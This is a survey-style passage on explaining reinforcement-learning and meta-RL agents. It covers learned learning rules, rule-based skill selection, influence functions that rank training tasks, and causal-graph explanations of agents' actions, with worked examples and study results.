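Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did not try to keep their learning rule, DiscoRL, simple. It outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it also worked on games outside its training set, such as NetHack, and a version trained on a wider range of environments was stronger. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL*, the accompanying code, provides the stronger version as trained weights, whereas Lu and colleagues could print a formula.

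An agent trained with DiscoRL makes predictions whose meaning is learned in the outer loop. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions contain information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how random the agent's policy would be. Telling a user that a prediction is related to upcoming large rewards is helpful, but it doesn't explain how the learning rule uses that prediction to change the agent. With DPO, by contrast, anyone can calculate the change from $r$ and $A$.

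We can't tell from DiscoRL's success whether strong rules must be unreadable, because there is no readable version to compare it with. But its designers improved its performance by using more environments and computing power, whereas Lu and colleagues had to limit their rule's inputs to keep it easy to analyze.

### A "meta-policy" that does not learn across tasks

A readable policy can also choose among skills that are neural networks. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) calls such a policy a meta-policy, but its system, NEXUS, is an ordinary two-level reinforcement learning agent, not a meta-RL agent. The policy selects among skills within a single game and does not learn across tasks.

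In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, NEXUS has three skills: surfacing, fighting enemies and rescuing divers. Under its rules, it surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if none of these conditions holds. A language model drafted the rules from the game's manual, and the researchers corrected them. Choosing a skill takes three checks on average. NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules select individual movements and shots, needs about 24.

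Emunds and colleagues compared three ways of choosing skills: a neural network, the rules alone, and rules that narrow the options for a network. The table also includes PQN, an ordinary agent without separate skills. The figures are averages over six training runs.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Kangaroo score | Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, network | 2,101 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 1,030 | 84% |
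| NEXUS, rules and network | 2,186 | 909 | 86% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 950 | 47% |

The rules did not lower the score in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, where the aim is to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, the agent with rules alone scored 45% fewer points than the one with a network but climbed further. The size of this gap in points is very uncertain because the network's Kangaroo scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,771. NUDGE scored only 47 in Seaquest but 1,522 in Kangaroo, so rules at the level of skills do not always score higher either.

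The researchers then removed all enemies from Seaquest without retraining the agents. The agent with rules scored 9,417, and the one with a network scored 0. The rule for nearby enemies never applied, so the agent with rules spent its time on the divers. It chose skills by the same rules as before, which depended only on what was on the screen, so its change in behavior did not come from learning about the new version of the game. A meta-RL agent, by contrast, can change its choices because of what happened earlier in the trial.

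## Which training tasks made the agent adapt as it does?

Even if an agent's learning rule isn't readable, a developer can still ask which training tasks produced it. The answer is a list of tasks ranked by how much each affected the way the agent adapts. Researchers can compute such rankings, but they have tested the main method only on small classifiers. A method designed for meta-RL uses the idea to improve agents rather than to explain them.

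The choice of training tasks affects how well an agent adapts. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), agents had to reach goals that could lie anywhere on a circle. Agents trained on goals from the whole circle adapted better than those whose training goals covered only part of it or favored some areas. Even sampling all tasks equally can miss important cases. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) gives the example of traffic accidents, which are rare in the data for training self-driving cars. However, these comparisons concern whole task distributions, and a developer with a failing agent would want to know how particular tasks affected it.

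### A robot that falls short

Consider an invented robot that moves along a track towards a goal it can't see. It has one trainable weight, $\theta$, which is the point it aims for on its first attempt. That attempt teaches it enough to move its aim halfway to the goal $g$, so its second aim is $\theta' = (\theta+g)/2$. Its loss is the square of the distance by which the second aim misses:

$$\ell(\theta) = (g-\theta')^2 = \tfrac14 (g-\theta)^2.$$

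The outer loop trains the robot on four goals, at 1, 2, 3 and 10 meters. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 4$, the mean of the four goals. When the robot is given a new goal at 12 meters, it aims at 4, then at 8, and stops 4 meters short, with a loss of 16. Which training tasks caused this error?

### Giving one task slightly more weight

*TLXML* (Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) answers this kind of question with influence functions, a statistical tool for tracing a model's behavior back to its training data. Earlier work applied the tool to single data points, while TLXML applies it to whole training tasks. It estimates how the loss on a new task would change if one training task were given slightly more weight.

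Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training task $i$ after the agent adapts to it from the weights $\theta$, and let $M$ be the number of training tasks.

1. The outer loop finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, $\frac1M\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$.
2. Give task $j$ a little extra weight by adding $\frac{\epsilon}{M}\ell_j(\theta)$. The minimum moves to $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, where the total gradient is again zero: $\frac1M\sum_i \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \frac{\epsilon}{M}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
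3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to zero. The result is $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \frac1M\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.
4. Solve for the movement of the weights, then multiply by the gradient of the new task's loss:

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{new}}}{d\epsilon} = -\frac1M\,\nabla\ell_{\text{new}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta).$$

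A negative value means more weight on task $j$ would have lowered the loss on the new task, so task $j$ helps. Computing each gradient requires differentiating through the inner loop, as in MAML's training.

For the robot, $H$ is 1/2 and the gradient of the new task's loss is −4. The 10-meter task has a gradient of −3, so extra weight on it moves the starting aim by $-\frac14 \cdot 2 \cdot (-3) = 1.5$ meters per unit of $\epsilon$. The 10-meter task's influence on the new task's loss is therefore $-4 \times 1.5 = -6$.

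| Training goal | Movement of the starting aim | Influence on the loss at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −0.75 | +3 |
| 2 m | −0.5 | +2 |
| 3 m | −0.25 | +1 |
| 10 m | +1.5 | −6 |

The robot falls short because three of its four training goals were close by. The formula predicts that giving the 10-meter task 10% more weight would lower the loss by 0.6, and retraining would lower it by 0.58. The estimate is less accurate for large changes. If the 10-meter task is removed ($\epsilon = -1$), the formula predicts a loss of 22, but a robot trained on the other three goals would have a loss of 25.

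### Making the calculation feasible

Real networks have thousands of weights or more, so inverting $H$ takes a lot of computation even in ordinary training. Meta-learning requires still more, because $H$ then contains the second derivatives of the adapted weights with respect to the starting weights. With $p$ adapted weights and $q$ starting weights, these form a table of $pq^2$ numbers.

Mitsuka and colleagues drop the terms that require this table and build $H$ from first derivatives alone, a method known as the Gauss-Newton approximation. The resources needed then grow with $pq$. The approximation is good when the network's predictions are close to the true probabilities. For a network with 4,803 weights, the exact calculation took nearly three hours and the approximation took 90 seconds. With 10,275 weights, the exact calculation ran out of memory. Where both ran, their scores had an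 average correlation of between 0.65 and 0.81, so the approximation preserves much of the ranking but not all.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a proper minimum. In a large network, many settings of the weights may fit the training tasks equally well, and $H$ then has no inverse. Mitsuka and colleagues ignore the directions in which the loss is flat and measure influence only in the remaining directions.

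### Does the ranking separate helpful tasks from unhelpful ones?

Mitsuka and colleagues ran experiments only on classification, not reinforcement learning. In a typical task, the model sees five images from each of five new classes, then sorts more images into those classes. The researchers used MAML and prototypical networks. A prototypical network assigns an image to the class whose average example is most similar.

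In the easiest test, a small network had memorized 128 training tasks, and the "new" task was a copy of one of them. The copied task should have ranked first, but on average it ranked 12.6 places below the top. After the researchers discarded the directions in which the loss curved downward, which cannot happen at a minimum, it ranked first every time. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the same correction improved the average from 66 places below the top to about 8, and discarding more directions brought it to 0.8.

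A harder test used 8,192 training tasks, 1,024 of which contained random noise instead of images. For each of 128 new tasks, the researchers checked whether the real training tasks scored higher on average than the noise tasks. Guessing would give about 64 successes.

| Method | Photographs | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 85.6 | 94.0 |
| Prototypical network | 95.6 | 81.2 |

These averages over five training runs are clearly better than chance. But a developer who relied on the method for a single failure would find noise ranked above real images in a quarter to a third of cases, or slightly more. (On simple artificial data, where the researchers could use the exact $H$, the method succeeded in 113 cases out of 128.)

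With few training tasks, the order was reversed. For a MAML network trained on 128 photograph tasks, 16 of them noise, the real tasks scored higher than the noise tasks in only 16.4 of 128 cases. The network got every training task right but only 31% of new images, compared with 20% for guessing. Mitsuka and colleagues suggest that an overfitted network benefits from only a few similar training tasks, and that most of the others do harm. If so, the ranking was right not to put noise last. The test can't settle this, because nobody measured each task's actual effect.

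Another experiment used tasks with related meanings. Training classes might include maples and oaks, and test classes other trees, such as pines and willows. For each of 1,024 new tasks, the experiment compared the training tasks that shared at least two categories like "trees" with the new task against the rest. TLXML scored the related tasks higher in 676 cases with MAML and 672 with prototypical networks, against 512 expected by chance. Task2Vec, an established measure of task similarity, did so in 657 cases but took about five times as long as TLXML with MAML.

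The most direct way to check whether tasks that seem harmful really are is to remove them and retrain. When Mitsuka and colleagues removed the 2,048 lowest-ranked of 8,192 tasks, accuracy went from 66.3% to 66.7%, which is not a significant change. They argue that an influence score applies only near the finished weights, so a task with a bad score may still have been useful earlier in training. When they instead moved the finished weights one step in the direction indicated by the scores, accuracy rose to 67.4%. Strengthening the best tasks in the same way raised it to as much as 68.0%, though too large a step reduced it to 59.5%. The scores were calculated from losses on test tasks, so a small step should improve performance on similar tasks if the calculation is right. The gain is evidence that the calculation works near the finished weights, but not that the low-ranked tasks had damaged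 the network during training.

### Would it work for a meta-RL agent?

Mitsuka and colleagues expect that extending the method to reinforcement learning will be straightforward, because the formula needs only gradients. The formula does carry over, with the negative expected return as the loss for a MAML agent and gradients that run through the memory for an RL² agent. But several of the conditions look harder to meet. An agent's gradients are noisy estimates from its own episodes, and changing its weights also changes which episodes it collects. The Gauss-Newton version in *TLXML* applies to a classification loss and would need a new derivation.

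Meta-reinforcement learning also often has no fixed list of training tasks to rank. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine agent trained on 20,000 randomly drawn pairs of machines, and learning that one particular pair was important would explain little. TLXML can deal with this by grouping tasks, since a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. A developer could compare the influence of all pairs with linked rates against that of all pairs with independent rates, or the influence of all nearby goals against that of all distant ones.

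### Finding critical tasks and reinforcing them

Liu and Zhu work directly on meta-RL in *Leveraging Explanation to Improve Generalization of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starting from an agent that adapts well to some tasks and badly to others. They model their approach on a student who does poorly on an exam question, looks up the most relevant exercises and practices those again.

Their first stage looks for "critical" training tasks, the ones most relevant to doing well where the agent now does badly. This can be written as an optimization on two levels. Let $J_i(\theta)$ be the agent's return on task $i$ after adapting, and give each training task a weight $w_i$:

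$$\max_w \sum_{k \in \text{poor}} J_k\big(\theta^*(w)\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w_i\, J_i(\theta).$$

The lower level trains an agent with the given weights, and the upper level adjusts the weights to raise the return on the poorly adapted tasks. The tasks with the largest final weights are the critical ones. A closely related measure, the influence score, gives the effect of slightly raising one weight when all the weights are equal, whereas this search can change all the weights by large amounts.

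For the robot that falls short at 12 meters, the search would put all the weight on the 10-meter task. Retraining with that weighting would make the starting aim 10 and the second aim 11, so the robot would miss by 1 meter instead of 4. But it would also overshoot the 1-meter goal by 4.5 meters instead of 1.5.

Liu and Zhu's second stage augments the critical tasks instead, which means creating additional training experience from them, for example by blending states that the agent encounters. The aim is for the agent to "pay more attention" to these tasks, and the researchers define attention by conditional mutual information. If $T$ stands for the critical tasks and $\tilde T$ for their augmented versions, this is

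$$I(\theta; \tilde T \mid T) = S(\theta \mid T) - S(\theta \mid T, \tilde T),$$

where $S$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that someone who knows the critical tasks could narrow the trained weights down to four equally likely settings, which is two bits of uncertainty. If learning the augmented versions as well narrows them down to two settings, the conditional mutual information is one bit. Exact copies of the original tasks would give zero, because they contain nothing new. A second two-level optimization searches for the augmentation that makes this quantity as large as possible.

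The quantity measures how much the weights retain from the augmented tasks, not whether what they retain is useful. Random disturbances could also leave traces in the weights, so Liu and Zhu prove separately that generalization improves after the augmentation. They also prove that the algorithm converges at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt K)$ over $K$ iterations, so halving the bound on the remaining error takes four times as many iterations. They report that five experiments support the method, two in the real world, two in the physics simulator MuJoCo and one in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

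### An origin, not a reason

A list of influential tasks can help a developer decide what to fix. If the robot fails on distant goals and the list shows that nearby goals dominated its training, the developer can add distant ones. If noise ranks high, the simulator may be faulty. Once someone has computed how each task changes the weights, TLXML can also produce explanations without the original training data, which helps if that data is private or too large to keep.

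The list does not give the reason for a move. Suppose a navigation agent turns left at a junction because it has just found a dead end on the right. The training tasks may explain why it treats dead ends as informative, but they are the same whichever side the dead end is on, so the reason for turning left lies in what happened in this trial. In principle, a developer could calculate each task's influence on the probability of turning left instead of on the loss, since the formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. That would connect the training tasks to a particular move but still leave out what the agent had inferred at the junction and how it used it.

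### Does a better agent confirm the explanation?

An agent can improve after someone reinforces its critical tasks even if the method misidentified the tasks behind the failure, because augmentation can help without a diagnosis. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* reported large gains in supervised meta-learning from mixing examples within tasks and swapping parts of images between classes. Liu and Zhu's agents might have improved for similar reasons, or because they trained for longer.

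To rule this out, one would augment the same number of randomly chosen tasks, with the same amount of extra training, and compare the results on the poorly adapted tasks. If augmenting the critical tasks helped more than augmenting the random ones, that would be good evidence that the critical tasks are relevant to the poorly adapted ones.

It would still not show that the critical tasks had caused the failure. For the robot, the critical task is the 10-meter goal, which was the only training task that moved its aim in the right direction. The three nearby goals caused the shortfall. Liu and Zhu's first stage looks for tasks that can repair a failure, so it may work correctly and still leave out the tasks that caused the failure. The sign of an influence score can identify both kinds of task, and retraining can check the score. Without the 10-meter goal, the robot's loss at 12 meters would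 rise from 16 to 25, and without the 1-meter goal it would fall to 12.25. On a real agent, each check requires running the outer loop again, preferably several times, because two training runs on the same tasks can produce agents that behave differently.

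## Can a causal model answer "why?" and "why not?" about an agent's actions?

Researchers have used causal models to answer both questions, and the answers helped people predict what an agent would do next. But most of these models describe how the environment responds to actions. They can show why an action was useful, which may not be why the agent chose it. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning agents, each trained on a single game or control task, not from meta-RL agents.

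### A causal graph with actions on its arrows

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) introduced the action influence model, a causal graph of the environment in which each arrow is labelled with an action. They built one for an agent that played a simplified version of StarCraft II. The agent could build a supply depot, build barracks, train a fighting unit or attack. Nine variables described the state of the game, including the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks.

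In this graph, arrows marked "train" run from supply depots and from barracks to fighting units. They apply only when the agent trains a unit. Each variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that affects it, such as

$$N = F_{N,\,\text{train}}(S, B),$$

where $N$ is the number of fighting units, $S$ the number of supply depots and $B$ the number of barracks. The researchers drew the arrows by hand. A regression program learned the equations from the agent's experience during training.

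To explain why the agent took an action, the program starts at the first variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. A long chain might overwhelm the listener, so the program keeps only that first variable and the ones directly before the rewards.

A "why not?" question requires a second chain. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 fighting units, and builds a supply depot. Someone asks why it did not build barracks.

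1. The chain for the action taken runs from supply depots to fighting units, and from there to destroyed enemy units and buildings.
2. The chain for the alternative runs from barracks to fighting units and on to the same two goals.
3. The program uses the model to work out the conditions under which building barracks would have been the best choice. They match the actual situation except that there are three supply depots instead of one.
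4. It keeps only this difference and adds the goals.
5. A template turns the result into a sentence: it is more desirable to build a supply depot, to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

Both actions serve the same goals, so the goals alone do not explain the preference. The contrast between one depot and three explains it, but the template's sentence leaves out both numbers.

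### Did the explanations help people?

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them into four equal groups. One group saw only videos of the agent. Another also received explanations from an older method, which names a relevant variable that the action is likely to increase. The other two groups received explanations from the action influence model, one in its basic form and the other in a detailed form that broke the actions into smaller ones.

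Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action. Those who received causal explanations saw a sentence and the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action after each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
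|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The basic model did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the older method (p = 0.034), but the detailed one did not do significantly better than either. The basic model's gain of 2.4 points over no explanation is worth slightly more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the videos alone taught people little that helped them predict.

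People also rated the basic model's explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older method's. Their trust in the agent and their ratings of how well they understood it did not differ significantly between the two methods.

The explanations may have improved people's predictions by teaching them StarCraft. Someone who understands the game can often predict a competent player's next move from what would be useful at that point, so a better prediction score does not show that people had learned how the agent decides.

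### Adding the action that comes next

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group first studied how people explain an agent's moves. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations, in which they often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

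The researchers kept the hand-drawn graph and added two parts. A recurrent network predicts the later action, which they call the distal action. A decision tree, trained to imitate the agent's choices, gives the conditions for each action. When the agent trains a marine (a fighting unit), the old explanation is that this produces more units, which serve the goal of destroying the enemy. The new one adds that the agent has fewer than the "optimal" 18 units and that training marines enables an attack. However, 18 is only the threshold where the imitated behavior changes in the tree, so it doesn't show that 18 units is the best number to have.

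The tree also gives a different kind of answer to "why not build barracks?". In another example, an agent with few fighting units and three barracks builds a supply depot. According to the tree, an agent with so few units builds a barracks if it has two or fewer barracks, and a supply depot otherwise. The program lowers the number of barracks until the tree's choice changes, then contrasts that number with the actual three. This answer is about the agent's own rule, and a researcher could test it by giving the real agent the same situation with fewer barracks.

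The paper gives the reason for adding the tree. The equations in an action influence model describe the environment, so they show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. To predict a move from those equations, the program has to assume that the agent will take whichever action makes the biggest difference. The tree does not need this assumption, and it predicted the agents' moves better on all six test tasks:

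| Task | Environment equations, best version | Tree that imitates the agent |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

However, the program leaves out of its explanation any variable in the tree that is not on the causal chain from the action to the reward. Suppose an agent built supply depots according to the game clock. The tree might reveal this, but the program would delete the clock as irrelevant, making the explanation more plausible but less faithful to how the agent decides.

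In a study with 90 people, distal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation in all three scenarios. They were significantly better than the older causal explanations only in the scenario where a person and an agent had to build something together. There, people chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's, and were right 81% of the time with distal explanations and 50% with the older ones. Knowing what the agent was preparing to do probably helped them coordinate with it.

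### Learning the graph from experience

Experts may not be able to draw a correct graph for a large environment. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, instead learn the arrows from the agent's recorded experience. Let $u_i$ be one of the current state variables or the action, $v_j$ a variable at the next step, and $u_{-i}$ all the current variables except $u_i$. The program draws an arrow from $u_i$ to $v_j$ exactly when

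$$u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i},$$

which means that $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ when everything else about the present is known.

One of their environments was Build-Marine, a game adapted from StarCraft II in which the agent earns a point for each new marine. Their agent built more supply depots as the game went on, so the number of depots rose with the clock. But given the current number of depots and the agent's action, the clock doesn't help predict the next number of depots. The learned graph therefore has no arrow from the clock to the depots.

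A network with an attention mechanism then estimates how much each arrow matters under a particular action. This also works for continuous actions, such as engine thrust, which the original action influence model could not handle. In an artificial environment with known dependencies, the combined method recovered them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for attention without the learned graph.

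To explain a move, the program simulates the next few steps and traces the causal model's arrows to the rewards. In one example, the agent built supply depots because this would raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps, for a reward of 6. The longer explanation adds that the depots let the agent build more barracks, which produce the marines.

The graph can only include dependencies that show up in the agent's experience. The Build-Marine graph has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the resources in StarCraft. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little with additional workers. Someone also has to divide the environment into variables first. The game's original interface provides hundreds, which the researchers reduced to six.

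### Effects between strategic features

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, studied games in which an agent commands many units at once. They argue that arrows tied to actions explain little in such games, because anyone watching can see that attacking units are there to destroy the enemy's base. Their graphs instead connect strategic features chosen by experts. In MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, these features are the numbers of each type of unit on each side.

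The procedure works as follows:

1. Replay the trained agent's games and record the features whenever any of them changes.
2. Pick two features, such as the agent's barracks and its Ranged units, which attack from a distance. Train a model to predict the next change in Ranged units from the number of barracks and all the other features. The model adds up many small regression trees and also estimates its own uncertainty.
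3. Use the model to predict the change twice, with the number of barracks at its average and at one standard deviation above, while holding the other features fixed. The difference is the estimated effect.
4. Draw an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero.
5. Repeat for every pair of features, in both directions.

If $b$ is the standardized number of barracks and $x$ stands for the other features, the estimated effect is $\tau(x) = f(1, x) - f(0, x)$. The global graph summarizes these effects over all the recorded games. A local model applies the same trained trees to one moment in a game and gives each arrow a numerical strength. A user can then ask, for example, how one more barracks would change the situation.

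With $n$ features, the number of models that Zhang and colleagues' method trains grows with $n^2$. Established algorithms such as PC test pairs of variables while holding various subsets of the others fixed. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with $n^{k+2}$, where $k$ is the largest number of neighbors that any variable has in the true graph. For 14 features and $k = 4$, that is about 7.5 million tests, compared with 182 models. The measured savings were smaller. With 14 features, Zhang and colleagues' method took 0.5 seconds, PC took 20.9 seconds, and FCI, a related algorithm, took 7.4 seconds.

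*CausalXRL* does not time the method of Yu and colleagues, a closer competitor whose number of tests also grows with $n^2$ because it needs only one test per pair of variables. Yu and colleagues give a total time that grows with $n^3$, but they include the time for each test, whereas the $n^2$ in *CausalXRL* counts only the pairs.

### How well the graphs predicted moves

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their local models matched the behavior of trained agents on four benchmarks. For this test, they used the original state variables, added the agent's action to the graph, and predicted the action from its direct causes, giving more weight to stronger arrows.

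| Benchmark | Linear model | Decision tree | *CausalXRL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The causal model came first on three benchmarks, but a plain decision tree beat it on CartPole. The gains on the other three may not come from the causal graph, because a sum of many trees usually predicts better than a single tree, and Zhang and colleagues did not test such a sum without the graph. Their figures also exclude moments when the local model had no arrow into the action and so offered no explanation.

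Eight people with long experience of strategy games then used the system on MicroRTS. Each answered prediction questions with and without the local causal models. Without the models, participants could look back at earlier moments in the game and see scores for how much each feature mattered. They answered all eight questions correctly with the causal models and four of eight without them.

That result is encouraging but weak. If each person answered one question of each kind, as the totals suggest, then four people did better with the causal model and nobody did worse. A split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The participants rated the local models 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents, and 4.00 or higher on every question about trust. One participant was confused by a loop in which Ranged units and Heavy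 units (strong close-range fighters) each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that it showed a production trade-off.

One sample question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. A local model nearly displays the answer. The question also tests knowledge of how the battle will unfold rather than how the agent makes decisions.

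### A useful action or the agent's reason?

Two agents playing Build-Marine could build supply depots for different reasons. One might build a depot when its army is about to reach the supply limit, and the other might build one every minute, whatever has happened in the game. A causal model of the game would give the same explanation for both, that depots make it possible to have more barracks and marines. This is true of the game, but the second agent builds a depot only because a minute has passed.

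Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the direct causes of each next-step variable are the same whatever policy the agent follows, so one cannot identify the policy from the causal graph. Their program uses the agent's policy to simulate later moves, but it takes the move to be explained as given, so it could produce an equally detailed causal chain for a move the agent would never make.

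In their experiment, they treat a link from the clock to the number of depots as a spurious correlation, which is correct for the game. But the clock was one of the agent's six state variables, and the agent kept adding depots as time passed, so the clock may well have been a cause of its decision to build. The graph of the game cannot represent that influence.

The same problem arises in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments. Its explanation method learns a function that predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state and action, then scores each feature $s_i$ by

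$$\text{Importance}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial s'}{\partial s_i}\right|\right].$$

This formula does not include the policy, so an explanation could rank a feature first even if the agent ignored that feature completely. The survey reports that these scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did, but stable explanations can still be unfaithful to the policy.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask why a policy succeeds or fails. They add small random shifts to a trained agent's actions and record the effect on its total reward. From these data, they learn a model with two variables: a summary of the states and actions, and the total reward it influences. On pendulum control and robot table tennis, the method revealed biases and failure modes in the trained policies.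 These interventions show how the actions affect reward, but finding out why the agent chose those actions would require intervening on its inputs or internal activity.

The objection is weaker for Build-Marine, where Yu and colleagues trained the policy on experience simulated by the same causal model that they used for explanations. The consequences in the explanation therefore shaped the policy. But the policy is a separate network that does not use the causal graph when it acts, and it may have learned a shortcut such as choosing actions by the clock.

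A capable agent mostly does what is useful, which is presumably why the environment equations could predict 94.7% of moves in StarCraft II. When the agent makes a mistake, a model of the environment can show that the move was bad, but not what led the agent to make it.

Zhang and colleagues say their graphs are a proxy for the policy's behavior and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. In one game, their local model suggested that either Ranged or Heavy units would reduce the enemy's Heavy units. The agent built a Ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy Heavy unit. The researchers then simulated building a Heavy unit instead, which also worked. Both outcomes support the model's account of the game, but they don't show why the agent chose the Ranged unit.

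The accuracy test on the four benchmarks comes closer to testing the agent's reasons, because its graphs have arrows into the action. An arrow from a feature to the action represents a claim that the policy's choice depends on that feature. Someone could check this by changing the feature in the agent's input, while keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the action changes.

### Features people choose, and causes they leave out

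*CausalXRL* can explain actions only in terms of features that experts have selected. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, several experts watch replays and propose features independently, discuss their disagreements while viewing the same clips, and then vote, with confident votes counting more. An accepted feature must be observable, clearly defined, plausibly relevant and not redundant.

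This should produce features that people understand. But an agent may rely on a pattern that no expert would think of, such as the exact position of one worker. Even if someone proposed that pattern, the requirement that features be plausibly relevant could exclude it. The explanation would then attribute the move to whichever accepted features vary with the pattern.

The method also assumes that no hidden confounder affects both a feature and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying the recorded features include all relevant state variables. That is hard to accept for MicroRTS, where the full state describes every cell of a 16-by-16 map but the strategic features only count units. The features omit positions, which affect both what the agent builds and what it loses.

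In an invented example, the agent loses two workers whenever the enemy's army is near its base and none otherwise. The army is near in 80% of cases where the agent has an extra Ranged unit and 20% of cases where it doesn't, because the agent builds these units when it is under threat. The agent therefore loses an average of 1.6 workers with the extra unit and 0.4 without it. A model that leaves out the army's position would wrongly estimate that the extra unit causes the loss of 1.2 workers, when it causes no losses.

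Zhang and colleagues checked how their graph changed when they made the test for an arrow stricter. Moving from a 90% interval to the standard 95% removed five arrows, including those from the agent's base to its workers and from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units. But in MicroRTS, bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavy units, so a missing arrow doesn't mean there is no causal connection. At 99%, the loop between Ranged and Heavy units also disappeared, so the trade-off that had puzzled one participant had weaker support than the arrows that remained.

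### When the graph changes with the task

A meta-RL agent's actions have another hidden cause, its memory. A causal graph with arrows only from the current state to the action would leave out what the agent learned earlier in the trial.

The environment's causal graph may also change from task to task. It can change within a single environment too, as when a switch opens a door only while the power is on. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* represents such changes with a "meta-causal graph", a collection of ordinary causal graphs with a rule for selecting the one that applies in a given state.

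The methods above need a lot of experience to learn a single graph. Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 samples for one version of LunarLander, while a meta-RL agent may have only a few dozen steps in a new task. The agent would have to infer the graph during the inner loop, using what it learned in the outer loop about which graphs are likely. MSGI, the agent in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies*, does this for graphs of subtasks.

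*Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks* (Nair, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that infers a graph of cause and effect. The agent enters a simulated house with unknown wiring and has to switch on a particular set of lights. A fixed routine first tries the switches, usually once each. A network uses the resulting images to update a graph of which switch controls which light. The policy then receives this graph, the current image and an image of the goal.

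This policy has no memory, so it can learn about the wiring only from the graph. An explanation that cites the graph is therefore a good candidate for a faithful one, as with MSGI. In houses with new wiring, the agent did better than a version that stored its observations in a recurrent memory, as the agents of Dasgupta and colleagues do. It performed nearly as well as a version given the true graph.

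Nair and colleagues describe this as meta-learning, but their agent did not learn from reward. They trained the graph network on the correct wiring diagrams and trained the policy to imitate a planner that knew the wiring. They also did not use the graph to answer people's questions.

A meta-RL agent could probably answer "why?" and "why not?" in a similar way if it acted on a graph that it inferred during each task, though this is an inference and not a result from these studies. The answer would have to come from the graph the agent had when it made the move, even if later evidence proved that graph wrong. It would also have to cover exploratory moves, such as pressing a switch to find out what it does, because a chain of arrows leading to a reward cannot explain those moves.

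## Can an agent learn to explain while it learns to act?

An agent can learn to produce explanations while it learns to act, and in some tasks this makes it much better at acting. But in the main experiments, the explanations were used only to train the agent, and researchers did not check whether they matched the real reasons for its choices. Some newer language agents write notes after a failed attempt to use in the next one. These notes can influence what the agent does, but they may be wrong or the agent may ignore them.

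### Finding the odd one out

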